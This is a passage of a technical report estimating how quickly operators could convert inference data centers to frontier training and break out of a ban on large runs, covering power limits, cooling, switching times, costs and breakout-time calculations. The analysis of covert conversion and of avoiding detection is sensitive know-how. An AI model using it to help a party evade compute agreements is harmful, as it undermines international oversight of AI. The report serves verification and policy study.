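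Circuit breakers enforce these limits by cutting the supply when the load stays too high for too long. A panel at the lowest level may tolerate a 10 percent overload for 17 minutes, but its breaker trips after one minute at 40 percent. A main switchboard's breaker can trip after one minute at a 15 percent overload.

Meta's cluster may run either training or inference, so Meta planned the site's power for pretraining, the most demanding use. A site planned this way needs no extra power to be converted to training. The same is probably true of most large clusters that labs move between research and serving. Power margins are likely to be thinner at sites built only for inference, where an operator may have packed more servers into each row or ordered a smaller grid connection. Backup power is less likely to be an obstacle, because serving sites need it more than training sites do. An outage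 at a serving site cuts off users, while a training run can restart from a saved copy of the model.

### Power oversubscription

Power oversubscription means installing more servers than the power supply could support if they all drew peak power at once. Cloud companies have done this for years. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) cites gains of 9 to 25 percent at Google and an increase in the safe level of oversubscription at Microsoft's Azure from about 6 to about 12 percent.

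*Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) showed that AI inference leaves power capacity unused. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, measured training and inference clusters at a large cloud provider. Their inference data come from the summer of 2023.

| | Training cluster | Inference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Peak draw as a share of the planned power | 97% | 79% |
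| Headroom | 3% | 21% |
| Largest rise within two seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern | All servers swing together every few seconds | Daily cycle with small variations |

A single inference server can draw as much power at its peak as a training server. It draws the most while its chips process a user's prompt, because they handle all the tokens at once. Generating the answer takes longer but draws less power, since the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Requests reach different servers at different times, so the peaks rarely coincide and the servers' total draw stays well below the sum of their individual maximums.

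In a simulation based on this cluster, Patel and colleagues added 30 percent more servers. Simple scaling would put the peak at 103 percent of the power budget (1.3 × 79), so the scheme relies on slowing some chips at busy moments. When a row reaches 80 percent of its budget, a control program lowers the clock speed of chips doing low-priority work. At 89 percent, it slows those chips further and, if necessary, also slightly slows the high-priority chips. If these steps fail, an emergency brake cuts every chip to a very low speed. In five simulated weeks, the brake never engaged, and low-priority work lost less than 2 percent of its throughput.

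The 30 percent figure is a simulated limit for A100 chips, and it is unclear how many operators pack serving sites so densely. Better controls could encourage more of them to do so. The 89 percent threshold leaves a wide margin because commands sent from outside a server took up to 40 seconds to take effect. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports a far shorter delay for commands sent from within the server on Nvidia's B200-generation chips. Part of the difference comes from where the commands are sent from, since even an A100 responds to internal commands within milliseconds. A lab that runs its own servers can use this faster method, but a cloud company often cannot reach inside a customer's virtual machine.

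### Training on an oversubscribed site

If an operator installs 130 servers in a hall with power for 100, and each draws 97 percent of its planned power during training, the total is 126 percent of the hall's power budget (130 × 0.97). Based on the breaker trip times in the Meta study, this overload would trip a main switchboard within about a minute.

The operator could switch off 27 of the 130 servers, or 21 percent, and run the other 103. It could also run all 130 and limit each to about 79 percent of its normal training power. Patel and colleagues tested such limits on A100s. For two of the three models they trained, lower clock speeds cut peak power by 22 percent and training speed by only 10 percent. At that rate, the 130 limited servers would do the work of 117 at full speed, compared with 103 under the first option.

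Both results exceed the 100 servers of a hall without oversubscription. The extra servers therefore help a party that breaks out, even though it cannot run them all at full power. Oversubscription does make estimates based on chip counts less accurate, because the hall's 130 servers train more slowly than 130 servers at full power would.

The operator would also have to control power differently, by setting the limits before the run starts. A program that reacts within 40 seconds can follow the slow changes in a serving cluster's power draw, but a training job can raise its draw by more than a third of the power budget in two seconds.

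Reinforcement learning would strain the supply less than pretraining because many of its machines only generate text. If 65 percent of the servers generated text at 79 percent of planned power and the rest trained at 97 percent, the hall would need 111 percent of its power budget, and the required cut would fall from about a fifth to a tenth. This estimate is optimistic because the servers may all start a new batch of attempts at the same time.

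### What power limits cost

Limiting power slows a chip relatively little at first because high clock speeds require high voltage. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly proportional to the voltage squared times the clock speed. If voltage falls in proportion to clock speed, a 10 percent slower clock reduces this switching power by 27 percent. The rest of the server's power changes less, so the server's total power falls by a smaller percentage.

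*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) measured how power limits affect the speed of H100s and H200s, using a matrix multiplication test. Between 500 and 700 watts, each step up in the power limit made the chips only 10 percent faster. Ardestani and colleagues simulated the same effect for pretraining on GB200s.

| Hardware and task | Cut in power | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
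| A100 server, training (Patel and colleagues) | 22% | 10% |
| H100 and H200, matrix multiplication (*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*) | 29%, from 700 to 500 watts | About 17% |
| GB200, simulated pretraining (Ardestani and colleagues) | 17%, from 1,200 to 1,000 watts | 5% |
| GB200, simulated pretraining (Ardestani and colleagues) | 25%, from 1,200 to 900 watts | 12% |

The 17 percent figure is based on assumed steps of 100 watts, and the test used high-precision numbers common in scientific computing. Training with lower-precision numbers may respond somewhat differently.

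The GB200 figures cover only the chip, which accounts for about 70 percent of the rack's power. If the rest of the rack used as much power as before, cutting the rack's total by 21 percent would require cutting chip power by 30 percent. A 1,200-watt chip would then run at about 850 watts, where the loss would be somewhat above 12 percent.

Some operators have already made the power savings that reduce performance least. Meta planned its site with a limit of 960 watts per chip because 86,000 slower chips would do more work than 74,000 at full power. After measuring the finished site, it raised the limit to 1,020 watts and gained 2 to 3 percent in speed. A further 30 percent cut would leave about 710 watts per chip. The chip's memory bandwidth already falls by 15 percent at 800 watts, so speed could fall almost as fast as power. The operator could still limit the loss to about 21 percent by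 switching off servers instead.

Very low power limits can make a chip slow down abruptly. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a Blackwell card with a normal limit of 600 watts answered a single user just as fast at 400 watts, but only a third as fast at 300. The test involved inference, and training may slow down at a different limit, which an operator would want to find before starting a large run.

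The cuts must also be even, because if one row of chips runs 10 percent slower, the whole synchronized job slows by about 10 percent. Meta's control program therefore gradually lowers the power limit for all the racks under an overloaded switchboard, sparing the largest training jobs where possible. It acts when the average load over seven seconds approaches 97 percent of the switchboard's limit, which leaves time before a breaker trips.

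### Measurements from 2026

Newer measurements confirm that inference leaves power headroom, but the amount depends heavily on the traffic and on how researchers define full power. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured H100 servers at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies and used the results to simulate whole data centers. With every server busy, a simulated inference site reached 80 percent of its rated power, almost the same share as in Patel's study.

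The simulated training site reached only 73 percent, but this is weak evidence against the idea that training needs more, because the jobs were small, with at most 16 servers and 64 chips. One of them fine-tuned a model while constantly moving data between the main processors and the GPUs, so the GPUs often had to wait. A frontier developer would try hard to remove such delays. The 97 percent from a production cluster is therefore a safer assumption for a large run, though a party with poorly tuned software might use less power because its chips did less work.

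Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, found more headroom than Patel and colleagues did. They simulated a row of A100 racks with a 600 kW limit, basing demand on a day of real coding requests to Azure. The row could hold 23 racks at the servers' rated power, but those racks peaked at about 250 kW under the simulated traffic. With that traffic, the row could hold 57 racks before reaching its limit.

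If all 57 racks drew their rated power, the row would need 2.5 times its limit. That overstates the problem, since Patel and colleagues never saw a server of this type use more than 5.7 of its rated 6.5 kW. The simulation assumes that everything in a server except the GPUs uses a constant 1 kW. Under that assumption, a server with eight 400-watt GPUs would need 4.2 kW at full draw, and the 57 racks, with four servers each, would need about 960 kW. This is 1.6 times the row's limit, so the operator would have to switch off 21 of the 57 racks, or 37 percent.

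A real operator would probably not pack a row so tightly. Wilkins and colleagues assumed that the racks receive requests independently and caution that fewer would fit if demand rose everywhere at once. AI agents could cause such surges, since one finished task can trigger several new requests.

The same simulation suggests that a smaller grid connection could limit a whole site. In it, 240 servers would require 1.19 MW at their rated power but would peak at 0.75 MW when serving users. A company that ordered only 0.75 MW would have 63 percent of the power needed to run all the servers at their rated load. Adding power capacity inside the building would not help until the utility could supply more.

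### Power swings

Even a site with enough power for training may have trouble with how quickly the demand changes. In each training step, the chips calculate at close to full power and then exchange gradients, when their power can fall almost to the idle level. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that these swings add up because all the chips follow the same rhythm, and puts the total at tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs.

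Saving a copy of the model causes another drop. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of nearly 1,800 fine-tuning runs and about 400 serving runs. In fine-tuning, power fell at every save as calculation largely stopped. In steady serving, power also fluctuated but did not return to the idle level. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that training makes the load of an entire facility fluctuate repeatedly and that inference does not. Inspectors may be able to use this difference as evidence of training.

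An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. Nvidia notes that power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, far longer than a training step. A sudden fall leaves the grid with energy it cannot use. After a transmission line fault in July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia disconnected within 82 seconds. The event was not caused by training, but it shows how much data center load a grid can lose at once.

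Repeated changes in load can be more dangerous than a single jump because of resonance. If the changes come at a frequency at which the grid naturally oscillates, they can build up those oscillations. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the variation in a large training job's power use occurred between 0.2 and 3 times per second. This range overlaps with the oscillations between distant parts of a grid, which usually happen less than once per second, and those between neighbouring power plants, which usually happen about one to 2.5 times per second. In January 2019, a faulty plant in Florida set off such oscillations when its output swung by about 200 MW, and they stopped only when the plant shut down.

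Choukse and colleagues also warn of damage to turbine shafts in power stations. The evidence for this is weaker, because they put the shafts' natural frequencies at 7 Hz or more, above the main range they measured in training. But abrupt power swings also contain higher frequencies, which could matter if the training job is large enough.

Utilities may limit how quickly a site's demand rises or falls and how much it varies at critical frequencies. Sites that break these limits can face penalties or an order to reduce their load. On-site equipment has limits too. Batteries that smooth every training step would charge and discharge thousands of times a day, and a generator that is the site's only power supply has no wider grid to absorb the changes. An inference-only site may never have needed protection against such swings in demand.

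### Smoothing the load

Engineers already have several ways to reduce power swings, and the cheapest need no new hardware.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Gives the chips meaningless calculations whenever their power drops | Wasted energy and a small loss of speed |
| Smoothing built into the chip | Keeps power above a set floor and limits how fast it changes | Wasted energy and a limited service life |
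| Energy storage in the rack | Charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they calculate | Extra hardware and space |

Meta's software can add nearly 800 watts of artificial load per GB200 and slows training by less than 3 percent. It removed the training-related power swings at a regional cluster. Microsoft's version reduced speed by less than 5 percent and also occupied many of the servers' main processors. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that the company could deploy quickly on its existing machines.

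Choukse and colleagues say the smoothing function in GB200 chips is more reliable at scale. In their simulation, a power floor at 90 percent of the chip's rating increased energy use by 10.5 percent. Brief peaks can still reach 110 percent, so the draw can vary by 20 percent of the rated power. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the site would also need software or energy storage. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a newer rack that combines a power cap, stored energy and deliberate chip activity.

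Oracle warns that the built-in function wears out after one to two years, while Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU. The disagreement matters to a cloud company that trains models continuously, but much less for a single prohibited run of a few months, which would end before the function wore out on either estimate.

Training across several sites with a low-communication method such as DiLoCo can also help, because the sites do not have to compute in sync and their power swings may partly cancel out across the grid. Each site would still have to manage the swings inside its own buildings.

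### Cooling

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a rack that draws 50 kW needs about 50 kW of cooling. Flowing air or water removes heat at a rate equal to its volume per second times its density, heat capacity and temperature rise. For the same volume and temperature rise, water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as air.

A standard rack with 72 GB200s draws about 130 kW, based on the power figures behind Epoch AI's fleet estimates. Cooling it with air that warms by 15 degrees Celsius would take about seven cubic metres of air per second. Three litres of water per second could remove the same heat while warming by only 10 degrees. Air cooling is still practical for less dense racks, and spreading the same chips across more racks makes each one easier to cool.

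| Rack | Power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16 H100s | 17.7 kW | Air |
| Four A100 servers, 32 chips | 26 kW | Air |
| Meta, 36 GB200s | 49 kW | Liquid at the chips, air in the hall |
| Standard design, 72 GB200s | About 130 kW | Liquid |

Converting a rack to training does not normally require a different type of cooling, because the rack's designers had to allow for the chips' full power. But the building must also be able to remove the combined heat when every rack runs hard. If peak draw rises from 79 to 97 percent of planned power, peak heat rises by 23 percent. In an oversubscribed hall, the limits that protect the power supply also limit the heat. Patel and colleagues did not find cooling to be a bottleneck with 30 percent more servers, although they expected it could become one at much higher densities.

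Training also removes the quieter hours that serving sites usually have at night. In one of Vercellino and colleagues' simulated inference sites, servers were busy 60 percent of the time, and power averaged 0.53 MW with a peak of 0.80 MW. If the site ran at its peak all day, it would produce 51 percent more heat but need no extra peak cooling capacity. The operator would pay for more electricity and perhaps more water, and would lose the quiet periods that are convenient for maintenance.

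Summer heat can slow training. At the Meta site, cooling equipment at times used more power than planners had expected, which left less for the chips. Demand at a serving site peaks during the day, when the air is also warmest, so its designers must already plan for both. A party training on such a site could lower the power limit on hot afternoons and raise it at night.

### The effect of one hot chip

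Cooling is never perfectly even, and small differences affect training more than serving. A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed. This holds up the whole job in synchronized training, as the slower chips did at Colossus 1, whereas in serving it delays only the users of one copy of the model.

Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, studied this effect on servers with eight AMD MI300X chips while training a model with 8 billion weights. Among four of the chips in one server, the highest typical temperature was 15.5 percent above the lowest, and the fastest typical clock was 6.2 percent above the slowest. The cooler chips started communicating early and had to continue until the slow chip caught up, which slowed them too because communication competes with calculation for a chip's resources. The researchers made training up to 6 percent faster by adjusting each chip's power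 limit.

A larger job is more likely to include an overheating chip. If one chip in 10,000 is overheating at any moment, a job with 100,000 chips will almost always contain several. However, the job runs at the speed of its slowest chip, so ten overheating chips slow it no more than one does. Operators can also remove the worst machines and continue with the rest. Uneven cooling would therefore probably slow a party's training by several percent, unless part of the cooling system failed.

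### Retrofitting, moving and building

A party could accept the slower speed, improve the site, move the chips or build a new site. Meta's site shows that an existing building can take much denser hardware. The site was designed for air cooling and has no building-wide liquid system, yet it holds GB200 chips, which require liquid cooling. Each rack of 36 chips stands between two cooling racks that transfer heat from the liquid to the air in the hall. The cooling racks add only about 3 percent to the servers' power use, but they take up a lot of floor space.

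Little direct evidence shows how long such changes take in a working AI hall. Adding batteries or cooling racks resembles installing a new cluster, so the estimates below draw on CoreWeave's installation times. Estimates for new sites use Finke's construction times.

| Measure | Likely time | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the chips' power or switch some off | Hours to days | 10–21% slower at 30% oversubscription |
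| Install smoothing software | Days to weeks | Up to 5% slower |
| Add cooling racks or batteries | One to three months | Recovers some speed if cooling or power swings were the problem |
| Move the racks to another finished hall | One to three months | Chips in transit do no work |
| Build a new site | Four to 12 months or more | Full speed |

Moving the racks only makes sense if another hall already has enough power, cooling and network links. A crew that could disconnect, transport and reinstall 20 racks a day would need ten weeks to move the 1,400 racks in the network example. Ardestani and colleagues considered it impractical to move AI racks even within the finished Meta site, because it would mean re-laying much of the fiber and interrupting the cluster. Meta could more easily move racks of supporting equipment away from the most heavily loaded switchboards.

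Getting a larger electricity supply could take longer than any of these measures, because the party may need a new grid connection and the utility needs spare generating capacity. Total US generating capacity grew by only 41 GW in 2024, or about 3 percent. A back-end network would also use some of the existing supply. At the Meta site, that network takes 8 to 9 percent of the power, so a serving site without one would have to reserve a similar share before it could train at full scale.

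### The combined loss of speed

At a site with 30 percent more servers than its power supply could run at full draw, power limits would reduce training speed by 10 to 21 percent. Smoothing software might reduce it by another 3 to 5 percent, and uneven heat by about 6 percent. Multiplying what remains after each loss gives 71 to 82 percent of full speed, so a run that would otherwise take 60 days would take 73 to 85 days. The delay may be smaller, since a chip with a lower power limit also produces less heat.

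Only a site as tightly packed as the 57-rack row would lose almost half its speed. With 37 percent of its racks off and the higher estimates for the other losses, it would run at 56 percent of full speed, so a 60-day run would take 107 days. This is the largest slowdown consistent with the simulations. Power limits would slow training little or not at all at sites planned for both training and inference.

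These losses are mostly too small to justify a long retrofit. Suppose an operator could restore a site from 71 percent to full speed by stopping all training for four months. The retrofit would let a run finish sooner only if the run needed almost ten months or more at full speed. For a shorter run, the operator would do better to start immediately at the slower pace.

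## How operators switch machines from serving to training

An operator with suitable chips, links and power still has to take the machines away from users and get one training job running on them. Some large operators already do a small version of this every night, when demand for AI services falls and they lend idle machines to other jobs until morning. Their records are the best evidence of how fast operators can switch, although most of the jobs are far smaller than a frontier training run.

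### Lending idle servers at night

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Aryl*, described an early system of this kind, designed around clusters at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In one week of October 2020, an inference cluster of about 4,000 GPUs was 95 percent occupied at its peak and 42 percent occupied before dawn. Training jobs in a separate cluster waited 50 minutes on average for free GPUs. Aryl moves servers between the two:

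1. The program that manages inference forecasts traffic and tells Aryl how many servers it can spare.
2. Aryl adds those servers to the list of machines that training jobs may use. It lends only whole servers, and only within one data center.
3. When traffic rises, Aryl first takes servers from jobs that can continue with fewer machines.
4. If it needs more, it stops some jobs, choosing servers so as to interrupt as few jobs as possible. The stopped jobs return to the queue.

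Li, Xu and colleagues tested the design in a simulation using 15 days of records from 3,544 training GPUs and 4,160 inference GPUs. The average wait fell from 51 to 33 minutes, and the average time to finish a job fell from 4.6 to 3.1 hours. Occupancy across both clusters rose from 52 to 66 percent. Part of the gain came from letting some jobs change how many GPUs they used. A smaller trial on 64 physical GPUs cut the average wait by 28 percent. Moving an interrupted job to other servers took 63 seconds on average, including saving and reloading its progress.

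Aryl's successor, *Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), predicts inference demand five minutes ahead and never lends the last 2 percent of the serving cluster to training. Its gains were almost the same as Aryl's, but both simulations used the same 15 days of records, so Lyra adds little independent evidence.

Both systems had to work around a hardware difference that has since largely disappeared. ByteDance served users on T4s, a much weaker chip than the V100s it used for training, and only 21 percent of its training jobs could run on either. DeepSeek serves its models on H800s, in the same number formats it uses for training. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the company's own account, says that all its nodes serve users during the day and that it moves some of them to research and training at night. A leading developer therefore makes this switch daily, but its serving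 fleet is small, with about 1,800 H800s in use on average.

Tencent has lent GPUs on a larger scale. *Resilience-Aware Elastic Scaling* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes its WeFlex system, which had run for over a year on more than 10,000 GPUs. WeFlex takes GPUs from recommender models that learn continuously from users' activity and lends them to other jobs, including language-model training and fine-tuning. Between midnight and 6 a.m., those jobs received about 65 percent of the GPUs they requested, up from about 40 percent without lending.

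### How much serving capacity is idle

*ModelLess*, a study from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, measured idle time on 1,100 H20s over a week. If the operator lent a model's chips after 60 seconds without a request, about 38 percent of the GPU time would be available to other work. The number of free chips varied, but about 300 were free almost all the time.

This result requires very fast switching. ModelLess keeps an idle model's weights in the server's main memory, so it can free the chips in about one second and restore a large model in about four seconds. A normal restart of the same model takes over four minutes, and too many users would give up waiting. With restarts that slow, less than 8 percent of the GPU time could be lent. Half of the idle periods last about a minute or less, but 59 percent of the idle GPU time falls in periods longer than an hour.

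The 38 percent is an upper limit from a replay of recorded traffic to models that few people use. A popular model has users at every hour, so a leading lab's idle share is probably much smaller. ModelLess also lends chips only for inference, not for calculating gradients.

Ant Group had about 3,000 more chips assigned to models with no real traffic, which it kept ready for tests or in case it needed to return to an older version. This is rare direct evidence of idle AI chips in China, though H20s are slow at training.

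Idle capacity matters mainly to a party that wants to train in secret while its services keep running, because a party that openly breaks the prohibition can take every chip and doesn't have to return any to serving when demand rises in the morning.

### The steps of a switch

Before a training job can start, the operator has to move users elsewhere or cut them off, stop the programs that serve them, and load the training software and data. The chips then have to connect to each other. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) reports how long these stages took for more than 28,000 jobs at ByteDance. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) does the same for some of Meta's largest jobs.

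| Step | Documented time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Free the chips of an idle model | About 1 second | *ModelLess* |
| Let low-priority jobs save their work and stop | 30–60 seconds | Wu and colleagues |
| Assign machines to the job | Seconds, or up to 5 minutes at the largest scale | Li, Zhi and colleagues; Salpekar and colleagues |
| Load the main software package | 20–40 seconds | Li, Zhi and colleagues |
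| Install other software and check the machines | 2–5 minutes | Li, Zhi and colleagues |
| Load a saved model | 3 minutes on 11,520 GPUs; 10 minutes for a model that also handles images | Li, Zhi and colleagues |
| Connect the chips | 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs; about 200 seconds for 98,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Complete the first training step | Up to several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for later steps | Salpekar and colleagues |

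The slowest times in the table add up to only about half an hour. ByteDance's jobs with more than 100 GPUs typically started in six or seven minutes, and the slowest took 15 minutes or more. At Tencent, an ordinary restart after a change in the number of GPUs took from 10 to more than 40 minutes. WeFlex cut this to tens of seconds, mainly by keeping the software and the saved model on the machines.

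These times are for jobs that engineers had already prepared for the cluster. A first run at a serving site also needs its training text, which may be stored elsewhere. At 4 bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens fill 80 terabytes, which would take about 18 hours to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. This delay is short, and training can begin before all the text arrives.

The time needed to test the links is harder to estimate. The figures for connecting the chips cover only the startup of a working network, not the search for bad cables or badly configured switches. A network that has carried only serving traffic may have unnoticed faults, because serving rarely makes every chip communicate at once.

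### From a few servers to one large job

A nightly lending system can give small jobs whichever servers are free, but a large training job needs blocks of machines that are close together in the network. In Meta's cluster, messages between GPUs in different buildings take 30 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack. An operator would therefore have to clear whole sections of a data center, including servers still in use.

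All the machines must also be ready before training can start. In one ByteDance job on 1,440 servers, most finished installing their software within 60 seconds, but the job had to wait for a few that took 92. Another launch, on 2,016 GPUs, failed because too many servers requested the same software package at once and some of the downloads failed. At Tencent, more than 90 percent of launches with three common training programs failed when the cloud system sent the start command without first checking that every machine was ready. None failed when the system checked first. Such faults are easy to fix once engineers understand them, but a team that has never launched a job of this size would probably meet many of them in its first days.

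Experienced teams also restart often. A ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full starts in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. At six or seven minutes each, the starts would have taken almost three hours.

Once the job is running, hardware failures become the main problem. A recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about one every two and a half hours across the whole job. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. The job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. ByteDance reached up to 97 percent on a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Tens of thousands of chips can therefore train together with little lost time if the operator has good recovery software.

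Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 GPUs would have one failure every 18 minutes. If all the chips stop and restart together, each recovery takes about 10 minutes, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. They instead divide the job into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. This cuts the interruption to 3 minutes and raises training time to 80 percent. A run that would take 60 days without failures would take 75 days with this method instead of 136.

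The 44 percent may be too pessimistic for a well-maintained fleet. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, 100,000 GPUs would have one failure about every 50 minutes, and even the 10-minute recovery would leave 80 percent of the time for training. A less experienced operator could do much worse. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that large jobs typically save their progress every 30 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, such a job would rarely reach its next save. ByteDance had to build its own system to be able to save after every step while slowing training by less than 1 percent.

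### How long setup would take

There appears to be no published record of anyone switching tens of thousands of chips from serving to a single training job. CoreWeave takes between weeks and three months to install newly delivered hardware, which gives a rough upper limit on how long the switch would take. Machines at a serving site are already installed and working, so setup should be faster unless the site needs a new network or more power.

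| Starting point | Likely setup time |
|---|---|
| Research cluster with its training software in place | Less than a day |
| Serving cluster with a back-end network, at a lab that also trains models | Several days to two weeks |
| Serving site that has a suitable network but has never trained a model | Two weeks to three months |

The first row follows fairly directly from the measured start times. The other two rows are judgements that allow for network tests, failed launches and debugging. A party could shorten the delay by starting with part of the fleet and adding groups of chips as they became ready.

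### What a switch would cost

A lab that trained only on its research chips would lose no sales, but chips used for serving can bring in far more than they cost to rent. According to the Chinese technology news site 智东西 (2025), DeepSeek calculated that its serving fleet would cost $87,072 a day to rent and would bring in $562,027 a day if every token sold at the price of its R1 model. Actual revenue was much lower because the website and app were free and its other prices were lower than R1's.

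The sums are much larger for a leading lab. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, cutting off every customer for a 60-day training run would cost about $7.4 billion in sales, and the lab would still owe rent on its chips. Customers who moved to a competitor might not return. A company would find this hard to justify to its investors, but a government that considered the result vital to its security could afford it.

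A cloud company that switched its machines to training would also break contracts with its customers. CoreWeave reported $25.9 billion in expected future revenue from its contracts at the end of March 2025. About $11 billion of this depended on delivering capacity and keeping the service available. A government that ordered the switch could promise compensation or change the law, though either step might alert other countries.

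Users would quickly notice if an operator withdrew many serving chips, and even a limited interruption can have measurable effects. When ordinary restarts stopped one of Tencent's video recommenders from learning for about 30 minutes at a time, users clicked on 7.5 percent fewer of its suggestions. Lending only idle chips is much less noticeable. In one version of the ModelLess replay, the average wait for an answer rose by 4 milliseconds. Customer complaints can therefore help detect a large conversion, but they are a poor way to detect a small one.

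### The people who run large jobs

Software handles most routine failures, but some need specialists. At Meta, 37 interruptions on the 32,000-GPU job came from chips that produced wrong numbers, often without any error message. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and finding a cause took several hours to several days. In one case, the fault showed up in only 32 of the model's 2 trillion weights. An inexperienced team might train on damaged weights for days before noticing.

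Meta also relies on tools its engineers built for this work. One compares records from every GPU to find the server holding up a job. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. A party without such tools would have to write them or search for faults by hand while thousands of chips stood idle.

Leading labs already have the necessary staff and software. A cloud company that only rents out machines knows its own hardware and network but may never have trained a large model. A government that seized a data center would need people from both kinds of company, and some might refuse to help. During a long ban, experienced staff would move to other work and become harder to find, and their software would fall out of date. Existing AI models could do some of the programming and troubleshooting, so a shortage of specialists would be more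 likely to delay a determined government than to stop it.

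## Calculating how long a breakout would take

Breakout time is the sum of the setup time and the time the training run takes:

Breakout time = setup time + target FLOP ÷ (chips × usable share × speed per chip × utilization)

An H100 has a rated peak of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization it performs 396 trillion, or about 3.4 × 10^19 per day. Suppose a party has 100,000 H100s, can use them all, and needs 5 × 10^26 operations, the estimate for training Grok 4. The run would take 146 days, and two weeks of setup would bring the breakout time to 160 days.

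The usable share accounts for whatever keeps part of the fleet out of the training run or slows the run down, such as power limits, unsuitable chips, machines that have to keep serving users, and efficiency lost when separate sites train together. Each loss should count only once. If a mix of old and new chips has already lowered a site's measured utilization, it should not also lower the usable share.

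### A range for each input

| Input | Range | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Setup time | Under a day to three months; up to four with a new back-end network | Whether the site has trained models before |
| Chips | 100,000 to 3.4 million H100e | A secret project at one end, Google's whole working fleet of late 2025 at the other |
| Usable share | 50–100% | Power limits and training across sites |
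| Speed per chip | 990 to 1,979 TFLOP/s | 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic |
| Utilization | 10–50% | Software, network, failures and type of training |
| Target | 10^24 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP | What the party wants to achieve |

The low end of the usable share combines two losses from earlier estimates. A tightly packed site might train at 71 percent of full speed, and merging the work of eight such sites might reduce that by a third, to about 47 percent.

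Most of the worked cases below assume 40 percent utilization, which is reasonable for an experienced developer but optimistic for others. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pretraining at two Chinese companies, partly because their H800 chips have slower links than H100s. For reinforcement learning, the paper's main text assumes 5 to 20 percent and its appendix assumes 1 to 10 percent. Reinforcement learning is slow because so much of it is inference. If half the operations in a run were reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization and the rest ran at 40 percent, the average would be 16 percent and the run would take 2.5 times as long as it would at 40 percent throughout.

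Training in 8-bit numbers could halve the time in theory, but the real gain may be smaller. Denain and Wu rate an H800 at 1,513 TFLOP/s in 8 bits, about 1.5 times its 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's estimates of fleet size are based on 8-bit speeds, but they can be combined with the 16-bit speed of 990 TFLOP/s used here for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast in 8 bits.

### The size of the largest training run

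In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though newer models have probably passed it. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites a New York Times estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations to train. The post also says that GPT-1 took 18 quintillion operations in 2018 and that the number has grown fifty-million-fold since then, which works out to about 9 × 10^26.

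A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, puts the largest current run at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, guesses that the model is Anthropic's Mythos 5, and projects 2 × 10^28 FLOP by 2028. The two estimates for 2026 are close enough to make 10^27 FLOP, twice the Grok 4 figure, a sensible target for a party that wants to match the present frontier.

The table gives the running time alone, at 990 TFLOP/s and 40 percent utilization, with every chip in use.

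| H100e | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft's ban) | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 10^27 (largest run of 2026) | 2 × 10^28 (forecast for 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | 5,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 146 days | 292 days | 16 years |
| 850,000 | 50 minutes | 17 days | 34 days | 1.9 years |
| 3.4 million | 12 minutes | 4 days | 9 days | 172 days |

In the 10^24 column, the times for 16 and 100,000 chips are 2.5 times as long as the MIRI draft's assumptions would give, because the draft assumes 8-bit speed and 50 percent utilization.

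The shortest times in the table are not achievable, because beyond the critical batch size extra chips hardly reduce the number of steps. If a small run needs 50,000 steps of at least one second each, it takes at least 14 hours, however many chips the fleet has. This limit matters little for the larger targets, which would take weeks or months anyway.

### Open conversion

A party that breaks an agreement openly can use all the chips it controls. A leading lab's research chips alone may be enough. OpenAI's 900,000 H100e of research capacity in late 2025 could perform 10^27 operations in about 32 days, with less than a day of setup.

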